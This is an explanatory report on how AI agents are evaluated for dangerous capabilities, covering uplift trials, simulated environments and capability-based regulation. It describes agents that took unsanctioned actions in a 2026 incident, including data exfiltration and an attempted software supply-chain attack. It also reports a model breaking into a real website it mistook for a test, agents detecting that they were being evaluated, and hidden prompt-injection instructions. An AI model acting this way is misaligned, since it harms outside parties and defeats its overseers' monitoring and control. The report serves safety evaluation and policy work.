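AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, also tests willingness, since the safe response is usually to refuse. ToolEmu mostly tests whether an agent handles ordinary but vague requests with care. Seah and colleagues drew on both and several other collections for 158 tasks about fraud and leaks of sensitive information. They adapted some of the tasks from chatbot tests by changing "how can I do this" to "do this for me" and adding tools. A model may respond differently to a request for action than to a request for a plan.

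| Task | Safe behaviour | What a failure may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful request, such as finding a fake passport | Refuse outright | Willingness to do harm |
| An ordinary request involving a file with harmful instructions hidden in it | Do the task and ignore the hidden instructions | Obedience to the wrong person, or excessive caution |
| A vague or risky request, such as posting messages when one contains a password | Ask for clarification, or leave out the password | Carelessness, or lack of skill |

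The last row mixes willingness with ability. Under the marking rules, an agent fails if it leaks the password or if it can't operate the tools, so a model could improve its pass rate by becoming more careful or merely more competent. On harmful requests, greater competence does not help, because only an outright refusal counts as a pass.

### From written plans to laboratory work

Simulated tools are less useful when the danger depends on physical work. A program can return "experiment succeeded" whether or not a person following the model's advice would succeed. Evaluators therefore run human uplift studies. AISI's 2024 *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* says these studies compare what people can do with AI to what they can do with existing tools such as internet search.

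Most early uplift studies in biology tested only written plans. In a 2024 study for the research organisation RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had teams plan biological attacks with or without a language model, and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. Later models gave more help. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an AISI result in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have.

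These studies have the same weakness as the everyday plans discussed earlier: somebody has to judge whether a plan would work without trying it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the next stage with a randomised trial. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five practical tasks. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that represents work with both peaceful and harmful uses.

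The study randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in. They then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

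| Result | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell culture task, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) |

The main outcome was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks, and the difference between the groups was well within what chance would produce. The AI group did better at cell culture, which involves keeping cells alive and growing, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended nearly every session (P = 0.025), though that comparison deserves a little less weight because AI help might affect who keeps coming. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average, and in fewer attempts.

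Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. On 21 of these steps, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the AI group. The steps come in sequence, so a group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead, which makes this weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. Still, their statistical model gave a probability between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI users were more likely to get further. When the researchers combined all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI help multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI hinders people, to 2.62.

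### How much the trial rules out

So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

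The trial would probably have detected a benefit as large as the one AISI found for written protocols. If AI had multiplied the odds by 4.7, about 19 of the 77 people in the AI group should have completed the core tasks, but only four did. The trial is therefore good evidence that the large gain in written plans did not carry over to practical success for these people, but weak evidence that AI gave them no help. The comparison is inexact because the two studies used different participants and tasks.

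Part of the problem was that the models gave bad advice. One core task required people to analyse sequences and choose matching materials, and the models often got both wrong. AI users submitted their first request for materials sooner than the other group, but were about as likely to request the correct ones. A beginner may have no way to tell that a plan that looks complete names the wrong ingredient. Experts, who write many of the questions in biology benchmarks, can spot such an error and ask a better follow-up question.

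Good advice can also be hard to follow. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a video can show how a healthy sample looks or how to hold an instrument. AI users sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a picture. People who used AI more did no better on the cell culture task. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less confident that the models were helping, while people without access became more convinced that AI would have helped.

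The trial can't show how many failures came from wrong advice and how many from participants' lack of skill. A third group with a correct written protocol would have helped to separate the two causes, much as the oracle plan did in τ²-bench. If most of that group had also failed, better advice alone would make little difference to beginners. If most had succeeded, a model that stopped recommending the wrong materials could change the result a great deal.

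The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and newer ones may give better advice. Hong and colleagues point to specialised biology models that make fewer errors of this kind, and they warn against treating their result as a worst case. People are also getting more practice with AI, and software that runs laboratory equipment could replace some of the manual skill that beginners lack. The 2025 result therefore can't rule out a large effect from a current model, though none of this shows that there would be one.

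In another respect, the trial made success easier than it would be outside, because participants did not have to find a laboratory, buy supplies or combine the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues supplied most of the affordances and measured what beginners could do with them. CSIS points out that the danger depends on what a person already has. A trained team with its own laboratory may lack only the advice, so a small effect on beginners doesn't imply a small effect on experts.

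### When a simulation is too obvious or too easy

A simulation protects outsiders, but its results may mislead if the model recognises that it is in one. In April 2026, AISI reported on a test of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on the institute's research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. An agent that can learn this much about its surroundings can probably also learn that it is being tested.

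A model that recognizes it is being tested may behave well because it expects somebody to check, or badly because it concludes that nobody can get hurt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider this result alongside the findings on the model's awareness of being tested.

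A model can also treat reality as a simulation, as Claude Mythos 5 did in one of the incidents Anthropic investigated. In another case, the security company Irregular was testing an OpenAI model in an environment mistakenly connected to the internet. According to OpenAI, the model mistook a real website for part of the exercise, broke into it through a basic weakness, and found and used the site's credentials.

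Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test in which the designers invented a company without noticing that its name matched a real internet domain. Such a coincidence is harmless if the agent has no route to the internet, but if a route is open by mistake, the agent may attack the domain's real owner while following its instructions exactly. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using only domains they own.

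A simulation can also leave out the obstacle that would have stopped the agent, such as the maintainer who refused the malicious code in AISI's July tests. The same attack would look easy if a simulated maintainer approved everything and impossible if it refused everything. When a language model plays the maintainer, the result depends partly on how suspicious that model is. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes the more general point that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one context will carry over to another.

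Evaluators of hacking often take a middle course and use a cyber range, a controlled network that imitates real systems. The agent uses real hacking tools and has to find real weaknesses, but the computers it attacks were set up for the test. This measures ability much better than a simulated tool that merely returns "access granted". It works less well for attacks that depend on deceiving people, because the imitation network has no employees.

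### How AISI changed its tests

AISI's July tests used cyber ranges, but the agents could also reach the open internet. AISI had allowed this partly because a capable human attacker would have the same access. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and AISI discovered them on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour of the discovery.

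In its incident report, AISI announced three changes, and on 1 October 2026 it published an update on its new security measures and the work that remained:

- Evaluators must justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. AISI is also adding detailed network controls to its cyber ranges, which it already used in its other evaluations.
- Monitoring software will follow each run live and be able to flag or block actions outside the test's limits.
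- Evaluators will design tasks on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and will limit in advance what it could do if it did. They will also check that the instructions for each task are correct and that an agent can solve it by the intended route.

Effective network controls have to distinguish between reading and writing. The most serious July attack went through GitHub, a site where programmers download software and submit changes to other people's projects. A rule that could only allow or block whole sites would either leave the same attack possible or cut the agents off from useful tools. Evaluators could instead let agents download from GitHub but not submit changes, or put copies of the necessary tools inside the range.

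Live monitoring would have shortened the three days in which the agents acted unnoticed. It is less reliable against a single harmful step, such as sending a message, which nobody can recall once a stranger has read it. A monitor that blocks an action before it takes effect avoids this problem, but it has to detect the harm from one request, and an attack may consist of many requests that each look ordinary.

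All of these restrictions make the tests less like a real attacker's working conditions. An agent that can't search the live internet may fail a task it would otherwise complete, so its score becomes a looser lower bound on what it could do. Evaluators can recover some realism by simulating the missing parts. In September, AISI published an evaluation in which agents can attempt unsanctioned attacks on a simulated software supply chain, the kind of attack that one of the July agents had attempted for real. GPT-6 Astra attempted these simulated attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The evaluation can be repeated without risk to any maintainer, but its designers already knew from July what kind of attack to look for.

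## Whether rules should rest on planning ability or on the whole system

Companies and regulators use capability tests to decide which models need extra security, which can be released, and with what restrictions. They can base these decisions on how well a model plans, on what it has access to, or on what the complete system achieves. The choice matters because a system can look harmless by one of these measures and dangerous by another.

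### Reasons to measure the two apart

A developer can give a system new tools in an afternoon without changing the model. Sharkey and colleagues treat affordances as a separate cause of harm because a system can become more dangerous without learning anything. If evaluators already know how well the model plans, they need to repeat only the part of the assessment that covers access.

Sun and colleagues found that even useless tools can lower a planning score, so a score measured with one set of tools doesn't always hold with another. An evaluator can get a more durable result by testing the model with several generous sets of tools and reporting its best performance, but that result mixes planning with skill at using tools.

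A second argument is that a strong planner is a risk even without tools, because someone could supply them. Suppose the best text-only models plan very well, while the agents that pursue goals in the world still plan badly. An agent that can send questions to one of those models will plan much better at once. One name for this unused ability is a planning overhang. It would help such agents more than it helps people, who can already plan at a human level.

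The agent would still have to describe its situation accurately, recognise a good answer and carry it out. The planning model might also refuse, and its developer could notice the requests. An overhang is a good reason to measure planning ability before a model has tools, but it doesn't make every strong planner an immediate danger.

Measuring planning ability separately from the power to act can also show what to restrict. A report that the system completed an attack doesn't show which remedy would work. CSIS recommends that safeguards protect the barrier that AI is weakening. If a model supplies biological knowledge but its users still need synthetic DNA, the companies that make it can check their customers and orders. If the danger comes from an agent's network connection, the developer can remove it and keep the model in use.

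Restricting a model's access to tools helps only while the developer controls the model. Anyone who steals the weights can connect the model to whatever tools they like, so a very capable model needs protection against theft even if the developer's own product gives it almost no tools.

### Reasons to judge the whole system

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the model is a poor target for regulation because powerful systems now combine several models with other software and hardware. The abilities and risks of these systems increasingly come from the scaffolding and the computing power used to run them.

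The main example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason before they answer, exposed a weakness in this kind of training threshold. The smaller model, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the threshold, yet it could beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. The o1 models also give better results when they have more time to think, which a training threshold doesn't measure.

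This is strong evidence against using training compute as a stand-in for ability, but weaker evidence against testing the model directly. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and that such properties may appear while a model is still in training.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to large developers rather than to whole systems. They would identify these developers by, for example, annual spending on AI research, and would look at everything those companies do. This settles who has to follow the rules, but a covered company still has to decide what to test. The approach could also miss a small firm that builds a dangerous scaffold around someone else's model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that harmful uses of AI may need other laws.

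Separate scores for planning and the ability to act can also hide how the two combine. CSIS argues that danger depends on the model's skills, the person using it, the steps of the task and the surroundings. As in the earlier examples, suppose an attack succeeds with probability P × A, where P is the chance that the system's plan is sound and A is the chance that it can carry out a sound plan.

Now suppose a rule restricts any system for which either number is above 0.8.

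| System | P | A | Chance of a successful attack | Restricted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent planner with little access | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9% | Yes |
| Good planner with good access | 0.75 | 0.75 | 56% | No |

A rule based only on planning ability can restrict a less dangerous system and miss a more dangerous one that plans less well but has more power to act. A regulator could instead multiply the scores for planning and power to act and set a limit on the result, but that estimate is wrong when an agent repairs its plan as it works. The complete system still has to be tested to check the estimate, and the separate scores can then help explain the test result.

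The most serious objection is that a low access score can be falsely reassuring. Sharkey and colleagues warned in 2023 that a capable system with few affordances might use them to get more, and OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026. A rule that exempts systems with little access would have exempted those agents.

Regulators can respond by treating each limit on access as a safeguard that needs its own test. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) already takes this approach to safety measures in general. Companies that sign it agree to assess how far these measures work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely they are to become less effective. To test a network restriction, evaluators could let an agent try to get past it in a sealed copy of the environment, and repeat the test with each stronger model.

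### When people supply the missing half

People can carry out a plan that an AI system wrote, and they can write plans for a system that is good only at carrying out tasks.

| | The AI system carries out the plan | People carry out the plan |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI system plans** | Autonomous agent | Text-only adviser |
| **People plan** | Capable tool | No AI involved |

Rules that apply only to systems able to complete an attack alone would not cover a text-only adviser. As CSIS argues, the danger from such an adviser depends on what its users already have. A state weapons programme has scientists, money and equipment, so a model that supplies one missing piece of knowledge could make a large difference.

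Rules based on planning ability would not cover a system that is superb at hacking and persuasion but can't form a strategy. An intelligence agency could still use such a system by having its staff choose the targets, decide when to act and when to hide, and give the system one task at a time. Stuxnet, the computer program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, couldn't plan either. People spent years planning the operation and gathering intelligence for it.

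This is largely the familiar problem of people misusing a powerful technology, so remedies such as policing and customer checks can help. Investigators can also find the messages and payments of people who direct an AI system, and one person can direct only a limited number of systems at once. But a single AI system may be useful for hacking, fraud and propaganda, and copying it costs almost nothing, so controlling who has it is harder than controlling who has centrifuges.

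Evaluators can test for both cases by supplying what is missing, either the plan or the ability to carry it out. They can give a model's plans to skilled people as well as beginners and measure how much the plans help. They can also give the system an expert's plan, as Barres and colleagues did for telephone support, and measure how much of it the system completes. A system may do very well with such a plan even if it does badly alone.

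### What European rules count

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning possible harm on a very large scale from the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is in this category if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a proxy for ability and doesn't measure how well a model reasons or what it has access to.

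The Commission can also designate a model after weighing the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's size, training data, results on capability tests, number of users, autonomy and access to tools. These criteria cover both ability and access. The annex lists tools under the heading of capability evaluations, so it doesn't separate the two as Sharkey and colleagues do.

The European Commission's guidance on AI agents adds that a model's autonomy or "tool use" can be decisive. "Tool use" could describe a model that uses tools well but comes with none, or one that uses them poorly but comes with many. The annex gives no weights, so the Commission would have to decide how much skill and access each count.

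The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter would like the Commission to rely less on training compute. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but hundreds of models may pass the compute threshold within a few years. They suggest exploring other thresholds, including ones related to capability.

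The Code is a voluntary way for providers to comply with the Act, and it separates the parts much more clearly. It lists possible sources of risk under three headings:

- **Capabilities** include long-term planning, operating autonomously and using tools.
- **Propensities** include seeking power and resisting changes to the model's goals.
- **Affordances and other sources** include access to tools, computing power and physical systems, the level of human oversight, and the number of users.

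Skill at using tools and access to tools are therefore on different lists. The third list covers more than affordances, as the term is used here, because it also includes factors such as how vulnerable the model's surroundings are.

These lists help providers identify risks, but the Code doesn't require a separate score for each. Its testing rules suggest a focus on the whole system. Providers must test a model with scaffolding and tools like those they expect it to have when it is used, and must draw out its abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could.

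The Code also requires providers to update their risk report if they have good reason to think that their case for the model's safety no longer holds. Under the Code, a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances, such as access to additional tools, can be such a reason. Either better reasoning or wider access can therefore trigger a new assessment.

However, the safety chapter applies to model providers, not to AI systems as such. A provider must consider the software that others may build its model into, but only as far as it can reasonably foresee that software. An outside firm could still combine a model with software that nobody had tested it with.

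### What company thresholds count

Google DeepMind has come closest to a trigger based on reasoning. AINews' *DeepMind Expands Frontier Safety Framework with New AI Risk Domains* reports that earlier versions of the company's framework included exploratory thresholds for instrumental reasoning. Instrumental reasoning means working out what would help achieve a goal, which might include deceiving the people in charge.

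The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a "Stealth and Situational Awareness" level in its section on misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. Situational awareness is a model's understanding of its own circumstances, such as whether somebody is monitoring it. Stealth partly involves acting, so this level covers more than reasoning, but it still concerns the model's abilities, not what it has access to.

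Access and propensity matter after a model reaches the capability level. Google DeepMind can accept the remaining risk if its safeguards are good enough, or if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous propensities. It must find the risk acceptable before releasing the model to outsiders or using it internally in high-risk ways, but not before developing it further.

The second condition is hard to establish. Sharkey and colleagues point out that evaluators must test a system in a representative range of settings to show that it has no tendency to use a dangerous ability.

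The framework's other thresholds concern what a model could help someone do, such as carry out a cyberattack. Google DeepMind defines each critical level as the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. It tries to test models with the scaffolding and computing power that others are likely to add. These thresholds therefore depend on how a model performs with plausible tools, even if the released product lacks them.

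The framework also separates the protection of model weights from safeguards on how people use the model. This makes sense because someone who steals the weights can run the model without any of the restrictions in the developer's product. Weight security should therefore depend on what the model could do with extensive access to tools, while restrictions on a product can depend on what that product can do or obtain.

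OpenAI's top threshold for cybersecurity depends on end-to-end performance. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach the "Critical" level. It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. A model that writes excellent plans but can't execute them would not meet the second description.

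In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for its unreleased model Astra. Much of its response was to limit access. It restricted the model's network connections and tools, isolated its tests, and paused internal work that didn't meet the new security requirements. End-to-end performance triggered the response, but OpenAI still had to know which parts of the system it could restrict.

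Anthropic has also used an end-to-end threshold. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2025), listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included a threshold for the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. The word "remotely" largely defines the access assumed, because it implies a computer and the usual accounts but no laboratory or robot. Other rules could likewise name the affordances that their thresholds assume.

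### One system under two rules

Suppose a company releases a model in March as a coding assistant that can only read documentation and answer questions. In June, the company gives the model a command line and a network connection without training it further. In September, the company releases a new version that plans much better, but removes the network connection. Evaluators test each version on 100 simulated attacks, with the results below.

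| Month | Attacks completed with the product's tools | Attacks completed with a command line and network |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0 | 35 |
| June | 35 | 35 |
| September | 5 | 60 |

The first rule requires a new assessment only when further training has made the model materially better. Google DeepMind does something similar when it checks for new capabilities in versions of a model that have just finished a stage of training. The second rule, like the Code, requires a new assessment after any material change in abilities or affordances.

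In June, the first rule treats the system as the same model as in March, so the old assessment stands, while the second treats it as a changed system that needs a new assessment. In September, both rules require a new assessment.

The difference in June matters only if the March assessment used the product's own tools. Evaluators who had also tried a command line and a network connection in March would already have known about the 35 attacks. Google DeepMind's practice of testing with likely scaffolding could therefore catch the danger early, if its evaluators guess the right tools.

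The September results show the opposite weakness in a rule based only on current performance. The product completes 30 fewer attacks than it did in June, so such a rule might relax restrictions on the product. But the model is now far more dangerous if anyone restores the connection, and in five attacks the agent found another way to connect.

### Auditing every new affordance

Sharkey and colleagues would require an audit before the change in June. They recommend one for any proposal that expands a system's affordances, which they take to include new tools and scaffolding, weaker safeguards, more users, and training in which a model learns by interacting with the world. An audit would include a risk assessment, an analysis of what might go wrong, and tests of the system.

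They also propose releasing systems in stages, first to trusted researchers and later to the public, with an audit before each stage. They think oversight should begin before release, because a model that learns from live conversations can affect people during training. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI supports this view, since its agents reached outside systems before any product release.

The main difficulty is the number of changes. Stein found more than 177,000 tools on public servers, and nobody could audit each one for every system that might use it. Sharkey and colleagues say they put safety ahead of cost in their framework, so it gives little help in deciding which changes are too small to matter.

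To stay practical, audits could cover only changes that give a system a new kind of effect, such as its first chance to spend money, open accounts or alter files outside its workspace. The developer could record the rest. This would miss some combinations of minor tools, like the calendar that let the office agent send unchecked invitations, so someone would also have to review the full list from time to time. Similarly, the Code generally requires companies to update the report on their most capable models every six months unless nothing relevant has changed.

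Audits of proposals can't cover new affordances that arrive without a proposal. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can add tools without asking. Sharkey and colleagues therefore advise against publishing weights until someone has shown that it is safe. Testers have to assume that users will give the model extensive tools. Agents may also obtain access that nobody meant to give them, so auditors have to consider what a tool connects to as well as what it is for.
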